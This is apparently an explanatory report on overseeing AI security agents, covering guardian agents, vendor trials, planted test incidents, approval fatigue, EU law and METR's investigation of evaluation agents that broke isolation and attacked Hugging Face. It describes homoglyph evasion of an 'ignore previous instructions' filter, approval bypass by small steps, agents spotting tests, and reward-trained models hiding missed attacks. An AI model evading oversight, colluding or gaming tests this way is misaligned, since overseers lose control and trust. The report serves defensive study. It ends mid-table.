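Tony is an early example of what the research firm Gartner (2025) calls a guardian agent, an AI-based technology that helps make interactions with AI trustworthy and secure. Guardian agents range from assistants that review content to autonomous agents that redirect or block other agents' actions. Gartner predicted that they would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Microsoft later used the same name for the agents in its Perception product that contain other agents.

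In February 2026 Gartner published a guide to this market. According to a vendor's article in The Hacker News (2026), the features Gartner considers mandatory include letting the customer trace each agent's actions and continuously evaluate its reliability. The summary by Cato Networks, another vendor, adds inspection and enforcement while the agent is running, and advises buyers to prefer guardians that are independent of the platforms they supervise. Tony would not meet that standard because it runs on OpenClaw, like the rest of the fleet.

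Supervision by an AI has an advantage over fixed rules. Zenity, a company that sells such a supervisor, gives the example of a rule that looks for the words "ignore previous instructions". The rule misses the phrase when two letters are replaced by similar ones from other alphabets, and it raises a false alarm when a document merely warns readers about the phrase. A model with access to what an agent has read, which tools it has and what it does next can evaluate the whole sequence. Zenity's system can also revoke access, isolate an agent or block an action, but the company does not explain who checks the system itself.

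A simple calculation shows when a supervisor with Tony's access is worth having. Suppose that:

- attackers have a probability *p* of taking over any given agent in a year
- the supervisor prevents a share *d* of those takeovers
- attackers have a probability *s* of taking over the supervisor, which opens every machine.

The supervisor changes the yearly risk to each machine from *p* to about *p*(1 − *d*) + *s*, ignoring the small chance that the agent and the supervisor are both taken over. It therefore reduces the risk only if *s* is smaller than *p* × *d*. If *p* is 2% and the supervisor prevents half of all takeovers, *s* has to be below 1%. If the supervisor is as easy to take over as the agents, at 2%, the risk would stay at about 2% even if it prevented every attack on them.

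The number of machines does not affect this comparison, because a larger fleet gives the supervisor more to protect and more to expose. But it does make the worst case worse, because attackers who would usually take over one machine at a time could take over all nine at once through the supervisor.

A company can improve the result by making the supervisor harder to attack or by giving it less power. If the supervisor can only suspend agents, an attacker who took it over could stop their work, which may be serious in a hospital, but could not use it to read patients' data.

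A guardian agent from another vendor avoids OpenClaw's flaws, but like any AI reviewer, it adds little independence if it reads the same files as Tony. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis of Gartner describes guardian agents as combining AI with deterministic checks, which do not follow planted instructions.

If a company added another agent to watch Tony and let it sign in to Tony's machine, anyone who took over the new agent could reach the other nine machines through Tony. The new agent would be the most valuable target in the fleet, and nothing would be watching it. Another agent added to supervise that one would have the same problem.

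A more useful design would let the new agent read the gateway's record of Tony's commands and suspend Tony's SSH access, but give it no access to any of the machines. The new agent would then have evidence that Tony cannot rewrite, and an attacker who took over the new agent could stop the audits but not reach Galadriel.

Someone still has to decide what to do when Tony's access is suspended. According to IT Brew, Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the consultancy Avanade, has a rule that no agent goes live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks. Tony's contact would need to receive the alerts about changed log settings directly and be able to cancel Tony's SSH keys without asking Tony to do it.

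## Testing an agent before giving it more authority: Microsoft's trial and planted incidents

Maiti did not measure how many faults Tony missed, so his paper gives little basis for deciding whether Tony should have more or less authority. A company that wants such evidence can look at other people's trials or stage its own tests. The best published trials come from Microsoft. They are randomised and clearly reported, but they measure people who work with an agent, and Microsoft was testing its own products. A company planning its own tests can draw mainly on an economic model of monitoring, some simple statistics and one large simulation.

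### A trial with 162 administrators

Microsoft's Conditional Access policies are rules for who may sign in and under what conditions. A policy might require a second proof of identity from anyone using an unfamiliar device. The Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for gaps and overlaps in these rules and suggests changes.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) recruited 162 freelancers with experience of managing identities, 129 of whom reported more than three years of it. They randomly assigned 79 to receive the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without the agent. Everyone could use web searches and other AI tools, so the trial measures what the agent adds to those. The participants worked on a simulated small organisation that they could view but not change. The fastest and most accurate participants earned the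 most.

| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two similar policies and merge them | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find which standard policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Bring new users under existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total, out of 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The total score was 48% higher with the agent. The average time fell from 61.9 minutes to 40.4, a drop of 35%, but the paper's headline figure is 43%. The researchers got that figure by estimating that the unassisted group would have needed about 71 minutes to match the assisted group's accuracy. The adjustment is reasonable, because people who give up on a hard task record short times, but it assumes that accuracy rises linearly with time.

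The scores are less reassuring for anyone considering letting the agent act. The score for missing policies combines the share of reported gaps that were real with the share of real gaps that participants reported. If the two shares were equal, both would be only 46%, even with the agent's help. In the last task, participants got full marks if they chose the right policy and covered at least half of the right users. That is lenient for a security task, because each user left out lacks the policy's protection.

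More importantly, the agent never changed anything in the trial. The paper doesn't report how the agent would have scored alone or how often people accepted its bad suggestions, and Bono and colleagues list over-reliance among the things they did not measure. This is partly a limit of the method. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers in such trials usually look for a change in human performance that results from access to AI. The result supports letting the agent recommend policies to experienced administrators, but it is not evidence that the agent would be safe if it could switch policies on.

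### When the agent says an email is safe

A companion trial did measure over-reliance. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 security analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdict on each email with a short explanation. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue of 25 by labelling one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious".

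The agent's mistakes did much more harm when it cleared a malicious email than when it flagged a harmless one. Analysts who saw a wrong "malicious" verdict agreed with it 54% of the time, while the unassisted group made the same mistake 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw no verdict.

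Bono concludes that people should not spend time on emails the agent considers harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already closes such emails without review, which saves a lot of work and may be the right choice if the verdicts are very accurate. But analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught just over half of its misses, which would not be caught without human review.

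A company could instead send analysts a random sample of the emails the agent called "harmless", without showing them the verdict. Based on the unassisted group's 17%, these analysts would probably find more of the agent's mistakes. They would also raise more false alarms, because the unassisted group correctly cleared 65% of the harmless emails, compared with 86% for the group that saw the verdicts. Sampling a few percent of these emails would add little work and still let the company estimate how much the agent misses.

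### Independent studies

Earlier trials have the same problem with independence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, classes a 2023 trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot as an unblinded vendor self-evaluation that nobody has independently replicated. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts using a Dropzone AI product investigated alerts 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurately than analysts using manual methods. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the study randomly divided 148 participants into two groups, who each worked through two scenarios. It tested one vendor's product, and it also measured people assisted by AI.

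For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), independent researchers Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of them worked as analysts and built an AI assistant. Its tools could only read data, and a person closed every ticket. Over the last four months, analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time. The researchers considered controlled experiments unfeasible there and did not independently check the accuracy of the closed tickets. People in Bono's phishing trial also reused wrong verdicts, so the high reuse rate may not mean the assistant was accurate.

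In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested models that could close alerts without a person. He simulated a large organisation, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems, and inserted 26 types of attack among ordinary activity, so he knew which attacks each stage missed. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

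Canale then improved the earlier stages and put a fixed policy ahead of the model to send the most serious alerts directly to analysts. In the new tests, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached a person whatever the model decided. The model lost none of the other 25, but in three fresh simulations it lost four. The study is a single-author preprint, and the task is easier in a simulation with complete logs than in a real company. Even so, it gives direct evidence of what happens when a model's decision is final, which Microsoft's Conditional Access trial could not address.

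### Why a monitor stops looking

A monitor's real working conditions also differ from a trial in that almost nothing is wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that security analysts may process tens of thousands of alerts a day, with only a negligible share confirmed as compromises. A monitor could therefore report "nothing wrong" every day without checking anything and nearly always be right.

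In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, the economist David Rahman (2012) proposed a contract for this problem. An earlier version (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills, so she hires Bob to do it. Bob can skip the counting if she pays him the same whatever he reports, or invent mismatches if she pays him a bonus for each one.

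In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The formal model has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. If Friday always works, Robinson learns nothing by watching him, so he stops. Friday then has no reason to work. The owner therefore secretly asks Friday to shirk on some days, and pays Robinson only when his report matches the request.

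Suppose watching costs Robinson $1 worth of effort and Friday shirks on request one day in ten. Rahman's formula pays Robinson 1/0.9, or $1.11, for correctly reporting that Friday worked and 1/0.1, or $10, for correctly reporting that he shirked. The table gives Robinson's average daily pay minus the cost of any effort.

| What Robinson does | Flat wage of $2 | Rahman's payments | The same payments plus half |
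|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports the truth | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Doesn't watch, always reports work | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Doesn't watch, always reports shirking | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 |

Under the flat wage, Robinson does better by not watching. Rahman's payments make Robinson indifferent between watching and not watching, which is enough for the proof. Slightly higher payments would make him prefer to watch.

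Rahman acknowledges two weaknesses in the contract. The rarer the staged violations, the larger the payments have to be. If the owner staged a violation on one day in 1,000, a correct report of shirking would earn $1,000. Friday could also tell Robinson what the owner had asked him to do.

Adding monitors does not necessarily help prevent collusion. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analysed a chain of self-interested guardians in which neighbours can make corrupt bargains. He concluded that if rewards and punishments are limited, "no one" will guard the guardians.

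An owner can also test an AI agent with questions whose answers the owner already knows, although the payments do not carry over because the agent earns no wage. Rahman gives a close example from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where workers who judge images occasionally receive one whose quality is already known. With software, these tests are used to measure how well the monitor performs rather than to motivate it.

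The company also has to count false alarms, which is the equivalent of the two-sided payment. Otherwise an agent could catch every planted problem by reporting every account as suspicious, just as Bob could claim a mismatch every night. Payments may still be useful for the vendor, which earns money, unlike the agent. A contract could tie part of the vendor's fee to the results, as long as the vendor does not know which cases are planted.

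### Planting incidents in a working company

A planted incident is a harmless problem staged in secret to test whether a monitor reports it. Internal audit at the hypothetical company could plant several kinds.

| Planted incident | Correct response | Failure it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A live account for an invented former clerk, with the right to change a dummy payment file | Report it within a week | Missing a weakness |
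| A dummy account that looks abandoned but runs a job once a year | Leave it alone or ask its owner | Harmful repair |
| A harmless instruction typed as a username in a failed sign-in | Report the text and do nothing it asks | Steering by an outsider |
| A question from a volunteer about records he may not see | Refuse | Misuse by an insider |

The company should keep a separate count for each row, because an agent that finds every forgotten account may still follow planted instructions.

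Keeping the test secret is unusually difficult. If internal audit describes it in a ticket, email or change request that the agent can read, the agent may know the answer before the test starts. This is the same as Rahman's problem with Friday and Robinson, but without any bad intent. The plan therefore has to stay outside the agent's view, with two or three people who know about it. One of them should be available whenever a planted incident is active, so that staff do not shut down the payment system over an invented clerk.

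Planted incidents can also contain clues that they are fake. If every planted account is two days old and has no sign-in history, the agent may recognise the pattern, or the vendor may unknowingly tune a later version to it. Canale checked his simulation for such clues by measuring how well the attacks could be separated from ordinary events, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.50 using identifiers alone and about 0.6 using timing and format. A company can run a similar check by mixing planted incidents with real past ones, removing the outcomes, and asking a colleague to tell them apart.

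### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the agent misses a share *m* of incidents. If the incidents are independent, the chance that it catches all of *n* plants is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *m*:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

| Plants, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
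|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An agent that catches all 60 planted incidents could therefore still miss real ones. If the company has 20 real incidents a year, an agent with a miss rate of 4.9% would miss about one a year. If the agent misses one of the 60 plants, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 7.7%.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The plants resemble the attacks that the company will really face.
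- The agent does not recognise them as tests, or treat them differently for any other reason.
- Each plant is a separate test. Sixty near-identical forgotten accounts may be little more than one test repeated.
- The agent stays the same throughout, including its model, instructions and tools.
- The company fixes the number of plants in advance and counts every one, including those it later considers unfair.

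The estimated miss rate can be badly wrong if the planted incidents don't resemble the real attacks. Canale's complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, or 88%, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types, or 17%. A company that planted only the familiar types would have estimated a miss rate of about 12%, when the rate for the unfamiliar types was 83%. Planting more incidents of the familiar types would not have corrected the estimate. Someone who did not configure the agent should therefore design a good share of the planted incidents, preferably from recent attacks on other organisations.

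Planting incidents is also slow. At five a month, the company needs a year to reach 60 and five years to reach 300, by which time the vendor will have changed the agent. Replaying recorded incidents in a copy of the company's systems can test the agent on hundreds of cases in a day. A few incidents planted in the real systems can then check whether it does as well there as in the copy. If it catches 300 of 300 replayed incidents but misses two of ten live ones, the company should suspect that the replay is unrealistic before it attributes the misses to chance.

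### Four hundred approvals a day

Many organisations plan to deal with an agent's mistakes by having a person approve its actions. Suppose the agent makes 400 proposals a day and a careful check takes two minutes. One person would need 13 hours and 20 minutes to review them all. If she had only an hour, she could spend nine seconds on each proposal.

Even with enough time, people are bad at finding rare problems. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early visual search experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained airport screeners and radiologists are susceptible too. Reading proposals differs from searching images, but an approver who has seen 399 sensible proposals is in a similar position.

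Planting bad proposals among the good ones would measure how many the approvers catch, but it might not make the approvers much better at catching them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises an earlier study of seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find the rare ones, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test images was no more sensitive than double screening. For the most serious proposals, a second independent approver may be more useful than extra tests of the first.

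Attackers can also exploit the approval process. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) summarises a year of work by the company's red team, staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Getting past human approval was the failure they exploited most consistently in deployed agents. Sometimes they wore people down with requests, and sometimes they reached a harmful result through small steps, none of which clearly needed review by itself. The summary doesn't give the number of tests or the success rate, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

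In the hypothetical company, the agent might propose on Monday to add a contractor's account to a project group, and on Thursday to let that group open the suppliers' bank details. Each proposal has a plausible reason, and the person who approves the second may not know about the first. That person would not find the contractor's name in Thursday's proposal, however carefully they read it.

Checking the result can catch problems that checking each step misses. Every night, a simple program could list everyone who can reach the payment file and a few other critical resources, and compare the list with the previous night's and with one that somebody approved in full, say, last quarter. The contractor would appear as a new name on Thursday night, however many steps it took to give him access. The program works only for resources the company has thought to list, and it finds the problem some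 hours late.

Microsoft recommends splitting combined actions into their parts before asking for approval, and writing the approver's summary from the agent's tool calls instead of its own description. It also recommends setting the level of approval based on how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. If 20 of the 400 proposals need a person's approval under such a rule, checking them carefully takes 40 minutes. The other 380 go ahead without human review, so the company needs good evidence about the agent before it classes them as routine.

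### Four levels of authority

An organisation could tie authority to evidence by letting the agent move up through four levels. The numbers here are examples, not established standards.

| Level | Example | Evidence before allowing it | Reasons to move the agent down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Report that the departed clerk's account is live | Limited access rights and a complete record of what the agent reads | It reads data outside its task |
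| Recommend | Propose disabling the account | 60 planted weaknesses, none missed, with few enough false alarms for staff to read | A missed plant, or a rise in rejected proposals |
| Make reversible changes | Disable the account | 300 varied proposals that experts checked, none harmful, and a rehearsed way to undo each type of change | A harmful change, a followed planted instruction or a gap in the record |
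| Make lasting changes | Delete the account and its files | All of the above, plus a person's approval for each change | The same reasons, or an approval given without checking |

Before giving the agent a new power, the company needs evidence of how the agent would use it. Catching 60 forgotten accounts shows that the agent can find problems, but is little evidence of what it would wrongly disable. To test that, the company can have the agent record the changes it would have made while administrators keep making the real decisions. If experts review 300 of these proposals and find none harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful changes is 1.0% at 95% confidence.

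That would still allow up to four harmful changes a day from a busy agent that makes 400. Limiting the agent to five changes an hour caps it at 120 a day and lowers the worst case to about one harmful change. Most companies can't gather the evidence needed for lasting changes. To show that fewer than one deletion in 10,000 is harmful, a company would need about 30,000 varied cases without a mistake. It is more practical to keep requiring a person to approve deletions, which should be rare enough for that person to read each request properly.

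Microsoft has built part of such a ladder into the agent from its trial. The agent can create a policy in "report-only" mode, in which Entra records what the policy would have done but blocks nobody. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout*, the agent then proposes a rollout in five phases, beginning with small groups that the policy is unlikely to disrupt. An administrator reviews the plan and starts each phase. If the policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in a phase, the rollout pauses. If the success rate drops below 90%, the policy returns to report-only mode.

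These automatic demotions are sensible for a policy that locks out many people at once, but less useful when blocking a few sign-ins would do serious harm. The year-end account might make one sign-in in 50,000, so blocking it would not come close to the 10% limit. The limits also react only to blocked sign-ins, so they would not reveal a policy that lets in someone it should keep out. The company would need to name its critical accounts and test each separately.

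Some permissions are also easy to place on the wrong level. The right to close alerts belongs with the right to make changes, even though anyone can reopen a closed alert and closing it changes no account. Few people return to closed alerts, and in Canale's simulation the models missed attacks by closing them. An administrator can re-enable a disabled account in a minute, but that helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

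A program that the agent cannot alter should demote it quickly and automatically by withdrawing its access rights. An attacker might trigger a demotion deliberately, so it is usually better to return the agent to making recommendations than to switch it off, and to alert the staff who must make its decisions in the meantime. Administrators also need a working emergency stop. According to Microsoft's documentation in December 2025, they could not stop or pause the Conditional Access agent once a run had started. That is tolerable for an agent whose new policies block nobody, but it would be a poor starting point for one that disables accounts.

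### Starting the count again after an update

A vendor's update can change the agent so much that the old evidence about it is useless. Models differ widely at this work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several on telling real attacks from false alarms, and accuracy ranged from 98% for GPT-5 on one set of alerts to 51% for GPT-4o-mini on another. The sets had only 100 and 35 alerts, and both models are now old. But a vendor that switches from a large model to a cheaper one to save money could cause a similar drop without changing the product's name.

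Further training of the same model can matter just as much. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts and tested it on types of attack it had not seen. After the first round of training, it wrongly closed 36% of the alerts that showed these attacks. After a second round of the same training, it wrongly closed 13%. When he replaced the second round with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its verdicts, the figure rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs.

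In those six runs, the share of false alarms the model closed also rose, from 89% to between 94% and 99%. A customer would have noticed a shorter queue and probably welcomed the update, even though the agent was missing more attacks. Only cases with known answers would have shown the increase in missed attacks.

After a change of model, instructions or tools, the company should therefore limit the agent to making recommendations again, replay the saved cases and restart the count of planted incidents. If the vendor updates the model every two months and the company plants five live incidents a month, it gets only ten results for each version. Even if the agent catches all ten, the upper bound on its failure rate is 25.9%, so most of the evidence will have to come from replays. For a small correction to one tool, the company might repeat only the tests that involve that tool, provided the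 vendor describes the change precisely.

The saved cases also become less useful as tests over time. If the company sends the vendor every incident the agent missed, the vendor can train the next version to catch exactly those, and the score will overstate the agent's improvement. The company should report the misses so they get fixed, but it should keep some cases private and write new ones every year.

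## Outside audit and legal duties: the EU, national guidance and an independent investigation

A company that tests its own agent is judging a product its security team chose, and the vendor wants to keep the contract. Someone independent of the team and the vendor may therefore need to check what the agent did, and would need access to the records.

Laws and official guidance set out what organisations must or should do, but they don't show that the measures work. The best evidence on outside checking comes from an investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026. The investigation is detailed and states its limits clearly, but the agents it examined were under evaluation and were not security agents.

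### Who can look, and who can insist

Suppose the company's agent disables the account used to close the books, and the finance manager doubts the security team's explanation. Four kinds of outsider could examine the case.

| Outsider | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Any company record, if the board allows it | Separate from the security team, but on the same payroll | Can go to the board, but depends on the contract for the vendor's records |
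| Certifying auditor | Systems and records within an agreed scope | A separate firm, usually chosen and paid by the organisation it audits | Can withhold the certificate |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of vendor and deployer | Can order disclosure and impose penalties |
| Incident investigator | Whatever an agreement or a law provides | Depends on who sets the terms | None, unless a law grants it |

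Internal audit is the easiest kind of audit to arrange, but the records it needs may be on the vendor's servers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a vendor that processes personal data on a company's behalf to allow audits and inspections by the company or an auditor the company appoints. An agent that reads staff sign-ins processes personal data, so the company can ask for this right even if the vendor's standard contract is vague about it.

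A certificate can show that the vendor had a procedure for approving changes and followed it in the cases the auditor sampled, but it can't explain why the agent disabled one account in October, which is what the finance manager wants to know.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes what internal audit found in a system of AI agents that checked the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. Auditors could not connect the logs of the agents' tool calls to the decisions about particular applicants. An outdated policy was still in the agents' document store, so the agents demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Separate reviews of access rights found accounts with permissions that no role justified. The findings come from the system's builders and concern one deployment, but they are plausible because they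 do not flatter the builders.

The same paper describes a gap in US bank supervision. In April 2026 US bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk management and excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Older law still requires a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered, so a planted instruction that secretly changes a decision can put the lender in breach even if nobody steals anything.

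### When a security agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. One entry covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work, or to be used in decisions about their promotion, dismissal or working conditions.

Every security agent observes some employee behaviour, such as sign-ins. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the vendor sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

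| Use of the agent | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Finding live accounts whose owners have left | Not high-risk, because it evaluates accounts rather than staff |
| Investigating a sign-in at three in the morning | Probably not high-risk if the purpose is to find an intruder, less clear if it is to judge the employee |
| Scoring all staff each week for signs of disloyalty and sending managers the ranking | Very probably high-risk |

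The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those with a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile people. An agent that learns each employee's normal behaviour and scores departures from it is probably profiling them, so its vendor could not rely on the exemption if the agent falls under Annex III. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, and courts have had no occasion to decide which systems are exempt.

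Annex III also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but a recital to the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A security agent is therefore not high-risk merely because it protects a power company.

A deployer can change an agent's classification by using it for a different purpose. If the company buys an agent meant for finding intruders and uses it to rank employees, the Act may treat the company as the system's provider, meaning the party that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. The company would then take on duties it had expected the vendor to handle.

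### What the Act requires, and from when

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. A system already on the market by its start date comes under the duties only once its design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an agent that regularly gets new models and tools.

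Three articles matter most for checking a high-risk agent afterwards:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. This falls mainly on the vendor.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively and stop it. As Guda and colleagues explain, the oversight has to be stronger for a more autonomous system.
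- **Article 26** applies to the deployer. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

Some existing products would need changes if they were classified as high-risk. In December 2025, administrators could not stop Microsoft's Conditional Access agent during a run, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. Microsoft keeps records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which would be slightly too short for the six-month minimum because six calendar months last at least 181 days. A deployer could export the records before they expire.

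Six months is also short for rare events. If the agent disables the year-end account in May and nobody notices until January, a company that kept logs only for the legal minimum will have lost the log entry that explains the decision.

The company can meet its duty to inform workers and still keep its tests secret. It can tell staff that an agent examines sign-ins, why it does so and what the consequences might be, without revealing which incidents the company has planted as tests.

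### Data-protection duties that already apply

The GDPR applies to the agent now, whether or not it is high-risk. Sign-in logs, job titles and access rights are personal data when they relate to identifiable employees.

Purpose limitation means that a company collects personal data for stated purposes and does not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. The hypothetical company keeps sign-in records to detect intruders. If a manager asks the agent who in her team starts work latest, the data and permissions may be the same as in a security investigation, but the purpose is different. A check on access rights alone would allow the question.

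Minimisation means using only the personal data needed for the purpose. It applies to what the agent produces as well as what it reads, so a case summary should not mention an employee's sick leave just because it appeared in the same record.

A data-protection impact assessment is a written analysis that a company must complete before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people. It describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. Under guidelines from EU data-protection authorities, processing that shows two of nine warning signs will usually need an assessment. An agent that watches the whole company may show three: systematic monitoring, combining separate sets of data, and using data about employees, who are in a weak position to object to their employer.

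If the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the measures, the company must consult the data-protection authority before using the agent. The regulator can then intervene before the agent does any harm, which few outside checks allow. However, the company writes the assessment itself and may underestimate the risk.

Keeping logs can conflict with minimising personal data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, but this exception does not permit a company to delete entries because they are inconvenient. If the company stores sensitive text separately from the main log, as described earlier, it can delete personal details and still keep proof of the action.

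### What national cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is advice, not law, but several of its recommendations are specific enough for an auditor to test:

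- Agents run in isolated environments with no write access to logs.
- Any request to delete logs waits until a person has reviewed it.
- System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.
- Several independent monitoring systems compare the agent's reports with system logs.
- Outside parties regularly review systems that hold high privileges.
- Policies define who is legally accountable for the agent and who owns its risks.

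One scenario in the guidance shows why the rule about logs is useful. An insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Without write access to the logs, it could have applied the patch but not destroyed the evidence.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, that rules out an agent that reads a whole organisation's access rights and business processes. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive, writing that agentic AI could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It still advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to ensure that people can review, audit and,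 where necessary, reverse an agent's actions. An organisation can follow both sets of advice if its agent starts by reading a few sources and recommending changes, though connecting the agent to everything on the first day would be hard to reconcile with either.

### NIST's initiative and the Singapore Consensus

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a wider programme on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines in the announcement but imposed no duties.

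In August NIST published more practical advice in a post that warned against shared credentials, long-lived tokens, overly broad access and the overuse of human approvals, according to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which are directly relevant to the stolen blueprint credential. NIST is also planning versions of its security-control catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents.

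*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent has its own accountable identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions are recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so a buyer should ask a vendor which ones its product meets instead of accepting a general claim of compliance.

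The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The Consensus makes the agent's developer responsible for building logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and the deployer responsible for configuring and protecting the logs for its own setting. Whoever runs the system that coordinates several agents is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

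| Source | Status for a private company that deploys a security agent |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding now, where EU data-protection law applies |
| AI Act duties for Annex III systems | Binding from 2 December 2027, if the agent is high-risk and the Act covers it |
| Joint guidance from the cyber agencies | Advice |
| NIST's principles and token guidelines | Voluntary, unless a contract or another rule adopts them |
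| Singapore Consensus | Shared research priorities and practices, with no legal force |

A company can make much of the voluntary material binding on its vendor by writing it into the contract. A clause such as "follows NIST guidance" would be too vague to enforce, but internal audit can test in an afternoon whether "the agent has no right to write to or delete its own logs".

### How METR reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face

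In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks could not be solved that way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated left each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They could ask for records and question OpenAI's researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

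OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, including some duplicates, which it selected by searching for use of the main message board. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

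To test how complete their collection of transcripts was, the investigators took 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records, and the same kind of comparison can reveal gaps in a company's own logs.

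| Question | What METR established | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
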